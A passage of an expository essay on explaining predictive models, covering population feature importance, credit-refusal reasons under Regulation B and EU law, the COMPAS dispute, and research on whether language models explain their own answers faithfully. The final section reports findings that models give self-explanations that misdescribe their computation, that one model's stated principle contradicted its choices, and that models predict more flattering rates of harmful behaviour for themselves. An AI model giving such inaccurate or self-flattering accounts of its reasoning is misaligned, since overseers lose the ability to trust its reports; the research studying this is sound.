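To check a single case quickly, Thackshanaramana averages the rank correlation between the explanations of every pair of models. When the average over four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana chose and tested these thresholds on the same datasets, so the figures may be too optimistic. They also measure agreement with another model, not with the truth. For example, good models of the newsgroup posts might all rely on "Posting", but their agreement would not be evidence of how atheists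 write.

In the example, averaging the explanations of models A and B gives the two features equal credit, which matches the true formula only because the formula happens to be symmetrical. D'Amour compares the situation to having several contradictory causal models that fit the same observations, and notes that averaging them rarely gives the right answer. Wang and colleagues tried averaging over ten good models. They report in the main text that this improved the directions from SHAP, but in the appendix that it made them significantly worse.

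### Importance without a chosen model

The third approach defines importance without referring to any fitted model. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) compares the best prediction anyone could make with all the features and the best prediction without the features in a set *S*:

$$\psi_S = V(f_0,P_0)-V(f_{0,-S},P_0)$$

$P_0$ is the population the data come from, and *V* is a measure of how good the predictions are, such as accuracy. $f_0$ is the best possible prediction function, and $f_{0,-S}$ is the best one that doesn't use *S*. For squared error, *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) writes the importance of feature *j* as

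$$\psi_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_{-j}])^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where *Y* is the outcome and $X_{-j}$ contains all the features except *j*.

Removing a feature here differs from scrambling it in a finished model, because the best prediction function adapts to the feature's absence. Gevaert and colleagues objected to retraining as a test of a particular network because the new network can use the same information from other features, but this is an advantage when the question is about the data.

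In the running example, the outcome has a variance of 1.95. The best prediction has a squared error of 1 with both features and 1.0475 without $x_1$, so the importance of $x_1$ is 0.0475/1.95, or about 2.4%, and $x_2$ has the same importance. These numbers no longer depend on whether someone fitted model A or model B, but they could easily mislead a reader into discarding both features, which together account for 49% of the variation in the outcome.

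*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) addresses this by averaging a feature's contribution over all possible sets of other features. $x_1$ alone accounts for 46.3% of the variation, and it adds 2.4% if $x_2$ is already available. Its Shapley importance is the average of these two figures, 24.4%, and $x_2$ has the same importance. The two importances now add up to 49%. The drawback, as with conditional Shapley values, is the number of sets to estimate.

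Estimating importance under this definition still requires a model. *Nonparametric Assessment of Variable Selection and Ranking Algorithms* (2023) notes that an analyst has to choose an algorithm to estimate the best prediction functions. If the algorithm can't find an interaction between two features, the estimates may miss their importance. The importance values also apply only to the population the data came from and the features recorded. If a lender adds a column that duplicates $x_1$, the importance of $x_1$ in the first formula drops to zero, because the copy can replace it.

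Population importance doesn't screen out suppressor variables either. In the earlier example where $x_2$ is pure noise, leaving it out lowers the best accuracy from 100% to 84%. Its importance is therefore 16 percentage points, or 8 in the Shapley version. To learn whether $x_2$ on its own is associated with the outcome, a researcher would do better to compare the outcome across values of $x_2$.

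## Reasons owed to people who are refused or scored

When a lender in the United States turns down a loan application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to the reasons. The lender owes her an explanation of the model it used to make that decision, even though other models might have predicted defaults just as accurately using different features.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the stated reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. Section 1002.9(b)(2) rules out answers such as "you did not reach a qualifying score". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, states in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and must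 include every one that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must list "age of automobile" in the notice, even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

The interpretation requires the reasons to explain the actual decision, even when several systems contribute to it. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score used the same factors. Lenders often use a credit score too, and another law requires them to disclose the key factors that lowered it. Listing those factors does not satisfy Regulation B, because they explain the credit score rather than the lender's decision.

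A lender can send a lawful notice and still tell the applicant very little. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence." The CFPB also considers more than four reasons unlikely to be helpful.

### Choosing which reasons to give

The interpretation doesn't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons, but it describes two acceptable ones for systems that give points for each factor. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and an applicant gets 30:

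| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 22 | 24 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 50 | 64 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls short by 12 points on residence and 8 on debts, so residence is the main reason. Compared with everyone, she falls short by 14 and 20, and debts become the main reason. When the score is the sum of the points for each factor, the second calculation gives the interventional Shapley values with their signs reversed, and the first differs only in its reference group. With two factors the lender would probably list both, but with fifteen the choice of method could determine which ones the applicant is told about. The interpretation also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either calculation, which is a loose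 condition if the two can disagree.

It is harder to apply to a neural network, which doesn't award separate points for each factor. The lender has to estimate each factor's contribution, for instance with Shapley values, and has no table of shortfalls to compare the estimates with. But the requirement to name only factors that were actually scored seems to rule out reporting a high conditional Shapley value for a feature that the model ignores.

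### What remains of the guidance on complex models

In *Circular 2022-03* (2022), one of two circulars on such models, the CFPB warned lenders that they could not excuse missing or inaccurate reasons by saying their technology was too complicated to understand. In a footnote to the Federal Register version, the CFPB (2022) noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders would have to be able to validate the approximation, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

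The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders who tick the nearest reason on a sample form. It said that if an algorithm refused an applicant because of her profession, telling her that she had "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future earnings. Similarly, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

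The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, so neither is in force (*Withdrawn Guidance*). America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the Bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations did not change.

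Most of what the circulars said therefore still applies. They were statements of policy that created no legal requirements of their own, and the ban on ticking the closest reason comes from the regulation's own commentary. But the comments on section 1002.9 have no equivalent of the footnote about validation. A lender must still give accurate reasons but has no official guidance on how to check an approximate explanation.

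The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB may also have issued new guidance. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a Circular 2026-03, dated May 5, that repeats the main points of the 2022 circular. Liput heads a company that sells risk-management services, and the CFPB's *Recent updates* page shows no such circular, so the report needs confirmation.

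### A car and a savings account

Suppose a lender records the age of each applicant's car and the amount of their savings, but its model uses only the car. The score is 100 minus 5 points for each year of the car's age, and the pass mark is 60. Among past borrowers, people with old cars tended to have little saved, and it was the lack of savings that made them miss payments. The car helps the model only because it is a sign of savings. The table shows one applicant as she is now, and after two possible changes:

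| | Car's age | Savings | Score | Decision | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 years | $500 | 40 | Refused | 70% |
| She inherits $5,000 | 12 years | $5,500 | 40 | Refused | 90% |
| A relative swaps cars with her | 4 years | $500 | 80 | Approved | 70% |

A data-specific explanation would name the applicant's savings, since savings predict repayment and the car adds nothing once they are known. That explanation would be false on a refusal notice, because the model never used her savings. If she built them up and applied again, the lender would still refuse her.

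A model-specific explanation would name the applicant's car as the reason for the refusal. Regulation B requires this explanation, and it is useful if the lender has the wrong car on file or she wants to know how to pass. But a newer car would not make her more likely to repay. If she spent her last $500 on one, she might pass the test and become a worse risk.

According to the 2023 circular, notices help applicants to "improve their credit status or rectify mistakes". The model-specific reason helps them rectify mistakes. It helps them improve their credit status only in the sense of raising their score, unless the model uses features that affect repayment. In this example, the lender chose a bad feature, and an accurate notice makes that easier to see. A notice that mentioned savings would make the model look more sensible than it is.

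### The procedure actually applied

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice had already held, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can count as such a decision if another company draws strongly on it. The agency could therefore owe the customer an explanation even though the operator had turned her down.

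In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025, the Court ruled that the applicant could ask for an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. Like "actually considered or scored", these words require a description of the system that assessed her, so a correct account of what usually predicts unpaid phone bills would not be enough.

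The Court also said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be intelligible enough. It suggested that an agency might satisfy the requirement by telling the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. For example, the agency could tell the applicant with the old car that she would have passed if her car had been no more than 8 years old.

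That sentence is a counterfactual explanation that is faithful to the model. If the model used more features, an agency could usually find several true sentences of this kind, some about the car and others about a previous address or an unpaid bill. The Court did not decide which of these an agency should choose, whether it may explain a complicated model through a simpler approximation, or how accurate the approximation would have to be. It did rule that an agency that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides what the person may see.

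Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses the system. It covers most of the kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, when a decision that relies on them has legal or similarly significant effects. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also applies to decisions that aren't solely automated. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

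The article doesn't mention features, weights or counterfactuals, so "the main elements of the decision" might mean the inputs that moved the score or the reasons of the person who read it. The two are nearly the same if a bank employee approves every application above 60 without looking further. But if she overrules the score in a third of cases, even a perfect explanation of the model would leave out much of the decision.

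The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 86 and for most of the duties on these high-risk systems. An amending law postponed the high-risk duties for systems such as credit scoring to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, on remedies, so it is not clear that its date moved too. On a literal reading, the right may already apply, but it depends on the Act's definition of high-risk systems, and the duties on those systems do not yet bind anyone.

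### The COMPAS scores

These laws put the duty to explain on someone who can examine the system, but outsiders often have only its results. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, gives scores from 1 to 10 based on criminal records and a questionnaire. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida, but not the formula that produced the scores.

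*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (ProPublica, 2016) compared defendants' risk scores with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

ProPublica also ran a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. It predicted whether a defendant got a medium or high score (5 or more) from race, sex, age, number of previous offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. Age was grouped into three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a medium or high score by 1.61. ProPublica reported this as a 45% higher likelihood of a higher score.

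The 45% applies to the regression's reference case, a man between 25 and 45 who faced a felony charge, had no previous offences and did not reoffend. His estimated chance of a medium or high score is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. If a white defendant's chance is 60%, the same coefficient puts the chance for an otherwise identical Black defendant at 71%, an increase of less than a fifth.

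Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant much the same for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own figures partly support this, since among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of those who were Black and 59% of those who were white reoffended. Other researchers then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't equalise both this percentage and the error rates that ProPublica had compared. The argument was about which measure of fairness matters, and both measures can be calculated without the formula.

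### When a stand-in takes the system's place

ProPublica's regression is a stand-in model fitted to imitate COMPAS from the outside, so its coefficients describe the stand-in, not COMPAS itself. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker argue that ProPublica's conclusion about how COMPAS depends on race rests on assumptions about age that the data contradict.

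Rudin, Wang and Coker started from the company's published description of COMPAS, in which the violence score depends linearly on age. If that were right, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with almost no other risk factors, would lie along a straight line. Instead, they followed a curve that fell more steeply among young adults than among older ones. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this curve from the scores and trained models to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. The models did about equally well either way. The researchers concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

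An invented example shows how a misdescribed age effect can turn into a race effect. Suppose a system gives 8 points to anyone aged 18 to 20 and 5 points to anyone aged 21 to 24, and uses nothing else. In group A, three quarters of the people under 25 are 20 or younger, while in group B only one quarter are. The average scores are

$$\text{A: } 0.75\times 8+0.25\times 5=7.25 \qquad \text{B: } 0.25\times 8+0.75\times 5=5.75$$

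A regression whose only information about age is that these people are under 25 will attribute the 1.5-point difference to group membership, although the system never receives group membership as an input. Conversely, if another system used the same age rule but added 1.5 points for everyone in group B, both averages would be 7.25, and the regression would find no group effect even though the system uses group membership directly.

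Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average than white defendants, so ProPublica's broad age bands could have produced part of its race coefficient. ProPublica had reported that the form had no question about race, so the criticism applies less to its account of the inputs than to its claim that the regression isolated the effect of race. The coefficient still correctly summarizes a pattern in the scores, but it doesn't show what produced that pattern.

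Rudin, Wang and Coker's models without race are also stand-ins for COMPAS, and equally accurate models can use different features. Their results therefore show that race isn't needed to predict the scores, but COMPAS may still use it, so "not necessarily" is the right wording. Their finding on age is firmer because it tests a stated formula, and outputs can show that a formula is wrong even when they can't identify the right one. The test does assume that the data include people of each age with very little else raising their scores.

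Two employees of Equivant, formerly Northpointe, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* (Jackson and Mendoza, 2020) that COMPAS is not a black box and that its risk scores use only a small part of the questionnaire's 137 answers. If so, mistakes in most of the answers wouldn't affect a risk score. But this is the company's description of its own product, and Rudin, Wang and Coker had complained that outsiders couldn't check such descriptions.

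LIME also fits a stand-in for the original model, but it can run the original on altered inputs. ProPublica could only observe real defendants, whose ages, records and races varied together. With access to COMPAS, someone could have entered the same record with a different age and compared the scores. Even a large sample of past scores can't replace this test if the features that matter always occur together.

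How a score treats groups is a separate question, and the score's outputs are enough to answer it. Rudin, Wang and Coker found that a simple model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, so a system can have very unequal error rates without using race. Changing the formula's inputs would not necessarily remove the inequality, and the absence of race from those inputs would not excuse it.

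Likewise, a researcher with a lender's records could compare refusal rates for men and women without seeing the model, but couldn't confirm from those records that "age of automobile" was the true reason for refusing a loan. If old cars and low savings nearly always go together, a substitute model that uses savings will reproduce the lender's decisions almost as well as one that uses the car's age. Cooley explains that the 2026 amendments to Regulation B removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effects on a group. The duty to give accurate reasons can't replace that test, because a lender could give every refused applicant a true reason while refusing one group far more often.

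Group statistics are little help to a person whose form contains a wrong entry. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was denied parole after a COMPAS assessment that he said contained a wrong answer about him. To show that the mistake mattered, he needed to know how much that answer counted in the score, but COMPAS's developer treated the weights as a trade secret.

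## Language models that explain their own answers

Unlike COMPAS, which gives a score but can't answer questions about it, a language model can explain its answers in ordinary prose when asked. Researchers call this a self-explanation. It is usually fluent and plausible, and a user can get one without seeing the model's weights.

When a language model explains its own answer, it is hard to tell where the explanation comes from. The model may report something about the computation that produced the answer, which would make the explanation model-specific. But language models also learn from text in which people explain how they reached all kinds of answers, so the model may instead write the explanation that this text makes likely for anyone who gives that answer. Such an explanation is closer to a data-specific one, because it would stay the same if a model that works differently had given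 the same answer.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the process with two formulas:

$$Y=f_\theta(X,U_Y),\qquad Z=g_\theta(X,Y,U_Z)$$

*X* is the prompt, *Y* the answer and *Z* the explanation. $U_Y$ and $U_Z$ cover other influences, such as the training data, the model's tendencies and chance. The formula for *Z* doesn't require the explanation to depend on how *f* produced the answer. Both functions use the same weights *θ*, so the explanation could depend on that process, but researchers have to test whether it does.

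### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows how far a model's explanation of an answer can differ from the way it computed that answer. Researchers at Anthropic asked the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

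Inside the model, they found two paths running in parallel:

- **Approximate size:** features for adding a number near 57 lead to features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 9 lead to features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and then to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model's explanation is partly right, because the model does use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But nothing in these paths corresponds to carrying a 1 or adding 3 and 5.

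The two methods would lead to different mistakes. Adding 42 and 37 involves no carrying, so the school method gives no obvious reason for the answer to be wrong by exactly ten. If a model combines a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit, a poor estimate could produce 69 or 89 instead of 79. The description of the paths would therefore be more useful than the self-explanation for deciding when to distrust the model's arithmetic, though the self-explanation would be better for a child learning to add.

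Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learns to add through a different process, which doesn't have to produce the method those explanations describe.

### How the researchers traced the sum

The tracing method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The researchers trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of Claude's neurons. These features resemble the latents of a sparse autoencoder. To label the addition features, they recorded the features' activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

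For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to the other features and to the output. They then remove the minor contributions and group similar features by hand. The resulting graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. They test this hypothesis by changing the features' activity in Claude itself.

In one of these tests, Claude had to supply the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The features for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 were also active here. When the researchers replaced them with the features for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if these features determine the last digit.

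The researchers also traced the answer 95 in the conversation where Claude went on to explain itself, and found the same features. So the mismatch isn't due to the question's different wording changing how Claude added.

The evidence that the two paths exist is stronger than the evidence that Claude doesn't carry. The replacement model is imperfect, and the graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens, so they could miss a carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

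Other models may add in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating this helix. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and could change one digit of the answer by intervening on the matching group. These findings may describe different aspects of similar computations. But if the models use different methods, the school explanation can't accurately describe all of them.

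### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

One test that doesn't require tracing is whether model A can predict its own behaviour better than model B can when B has the same information about A. If B does just as well, A's predictions are not evidence that A has special knowledge of itself.

Binder, Chua and colleagues ran this test in *Looking Inward* (2024). (This is a different Binder from the one who criticised the randomisation test.) They asked models about hypothetical answers, such as what the second character would be if the model completed a given sentence. They asked for a property of the answer because a model could produce the whole answer just by completing the sentence. Before training, models did about as well as a program that always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then trained model A on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained model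 B on the same number of examples of A's behaviour, and tested both on new kinds of task.

| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, changing an answer when challenged | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

On short answers, each model predicted its own answers better than another model did, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's answers levelled off at about 35%.

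In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of another model's answers. The training included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. Where GPT-4o's behaviour changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, whereas a memorised self-description would still have described the old behaviour.

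Binder, Chua and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. To predict the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", it may internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. But a model that predicts its answers by producing them doesn't need any information about how it reaches them. Claude could predict this way that it would answer 95 and still describe incorrectly how it adds.

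The advantage also disappeared on the question closest to an explanation, which was whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer. Both models predicted this much better than the 50% baseline, but Llama was no more accurate about itself than GPT-4o, which had learned from examples.

### When the other model is a near-copy

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used a stricter comparison on 21 open models, without training them to predict their own behavior. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, which measures its grammatical knowledge independently of what it writes about grammar. They found no evidence that a model's answers to questions about grammar and word prediction matched its own probabilities better than they matched the probabilities of another model with nearly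 identical knowledge.

A near-copy controls well for knowledge that both models share, but it makes failure harder to interpret. In the flu example, f₂ was f₁ with every number doubled. A correct explanation of f₁ is also correct for f₂, so each model would explain the other as well as it explains itself. If B works the same way as A, B's success doesn't show that A's explanation is generic. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) also cautions that the conclusion that models don't introspect rests on null results.

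The comparison can also use a much simpler system than another language model. In earlier experiments, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. Its success seemed to show that it was aware of its own activity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained simple classifiers on only the vectors for the input words, taken before the model processed the words in context. These classifiers matched or beat the model, so the model could have labelled the sentences by what they were about.

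Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which a model reports whether someone has added a concept to its internal activity. They included trials where the prompt only told the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often wrongly reported internal interference in these trials, so they may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for self-monitoring is insufficient, but they do not claim that models lack it.

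### Does an explanation help someone predict the model?

These experiments test self-knowledge, but users mostly see explanations of particular answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested such explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made yes-or-no judgements about cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in one or two features, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

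$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it adds 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so its score is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer:

| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation |
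|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was always better, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to privileged self-knowledge. A simpler interpretation is that a model has consistent opinions. A model that tends to give weight to cholesterol may mention it whenever someone asks about heart disease. That explanation would be specific to the model even if the model had not examined how it reached this particular diagnosis.

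Explanations from the other model family provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. The researchers used a substitute only when the two models had agreed about the case, so this doesn't show that self-explanations are mostly generic. If both models relied on the patient's chest pain, either model's explanation would be true of both. Even a generic explanation can help a user predict the model's next answer, but not choose between models.

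On average the explanations helped, but in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, they led every predictor to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car away from four men and into four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

The order of the answer and explanation also matters. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation may influence the decision. Mayne and colleagues randomized the order. When the explanation comes first, it is part of the model's input for the answer, so it can be accurate because it helped cause that answer.

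### A theory of AI assistants in general

The largest recent comparison found no advantage. In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar tested nine kinds of behaviour in six smaller models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran the frontier models both with and without reasoning. For each behaviour, they measured how its rate varied between conditions, such as how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each of many academic subjects. They then asked the model to predict the rates.

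| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Same questions, but about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

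The 0.35 overstates how well another model does, because averaging several answers cancels some of their errors. In a fairer comparison, a model's answers matched its own behaviour only 0.02 more closely than they matched other models' behaviour. The frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying what was distinctive about their own behaviour.

The obvious objection is that if all the models behave alike, there is nothing distinctive to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is with

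$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the other models' average, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If these are 0.6 and 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation is specific to the model. The estimate was only about 4% for a test of which subjects models find hard, so equal predictions there prove little. It was among the highest for a test of demographic bias, yet on that test the questions about the model itself and about AI agents in general did equally well, with a correlation of 0.26.

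The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was more flattering answers. For harmful behaviours, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

These results are compatible with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found. The predictors in that study had seen the model's answer to a nearly identical case and its explanation of that answer. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates of behaviour across many situations, which is harder and requires a model to know its general tendencies.

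### Training models to explain themselves

Models might explain themselves better if they had correct explanations to learn from. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on the results of interpretability experiments. For one task, they inserted a feature from Llama 3.1 8B into the model being trained, in place of a word, and trained the model to describe what activates the feature, such as "city names". The table scores several explainers out of 100 on new features and on whole activation vectors.

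| Explainer | New features | Whole activation vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model being studied, explained that model's features as well as the model itself did, while a much larger Llama did worse. Explainers seem to do better when they represent information in a similar way to the model they explain. The larger Llama scored only 12.6 on whole vectors until Li and colleagues trained a conversion between the two models' representations. A model does have an advantage in explaining itself, but the advantage may only be that it can use its own vectors without conversion.

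In another task, Qwen3 8B learned to predict what would happen to its answer to a multiple-choice question if someone removed a hint such as "Hint: A" from the prompt. It was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained on the same examples and 8.9% for Qwen before training. For changes to Qwen's internal activity instead of the prompt, the figures were 64.0%, 54.1% and 5.0%.

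Planted hints are a narrow test, because the researchers know in advance what might have influenced the answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that nobody had planted. In one example, the parameter names "max" and "min" led Gemma 3 27B to misread a line of code that produces whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model described the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts, but made this mistake only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

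Karvonen and colleagues trained models on thousands of such experiments to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on new cases, including prompts from a different source and the older hint questions. Training them to write open-ended explanations, the kind users normally read, had mixed results. The researchers don't claim that the models learned to introspect. A model could also improve by learning that misleading names cause mistakes, as they probably do in many models.

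Training can also change what the model is supposed to describe. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but changed the behaviour, so the model partly described how it had behaved before the training.

### Changing the cause and checking the report

A model can describe its internal activity accurately without using that activity to produce the description. If a neuron is usually active when the prompt mentions Paris, the model could learn to respond to the word "Paris" by reporting that the neuron is active. A researcher can test for this by switching the neuron off, keeping the prompt the same and seeing whether the report changes.

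*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) applies this kind of test to models trained to report signals such as the activity of single neurons. After ordinary training, the models' reports were accurate but failed when researchers changed the signals directly. Including such changes in the training made the reports depend on the signals. A comparison between two models might not have revealed the original fault, because a model that had only learned which words go with its own neurons might still report their activity better than another model could.

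Another October study, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), found that models can learn to describe their own behaviour accurately without being trained to. The researchers trained Qwen3 models to make a certain kind of decision and checked whether the models' descriptions of their behaviour matched what they did. By one point in the training, the decision score had risen moderately to 0.92 and the score for accurate self-description had risen sharply to 0.83. Experiments on the models' layers suggested that the decisions and the accurate descriptions had a common cause inside the model. This is more direct evidence of a model-specific explanation than a successful prediction is, but it comes from a single task that the models were trained on.
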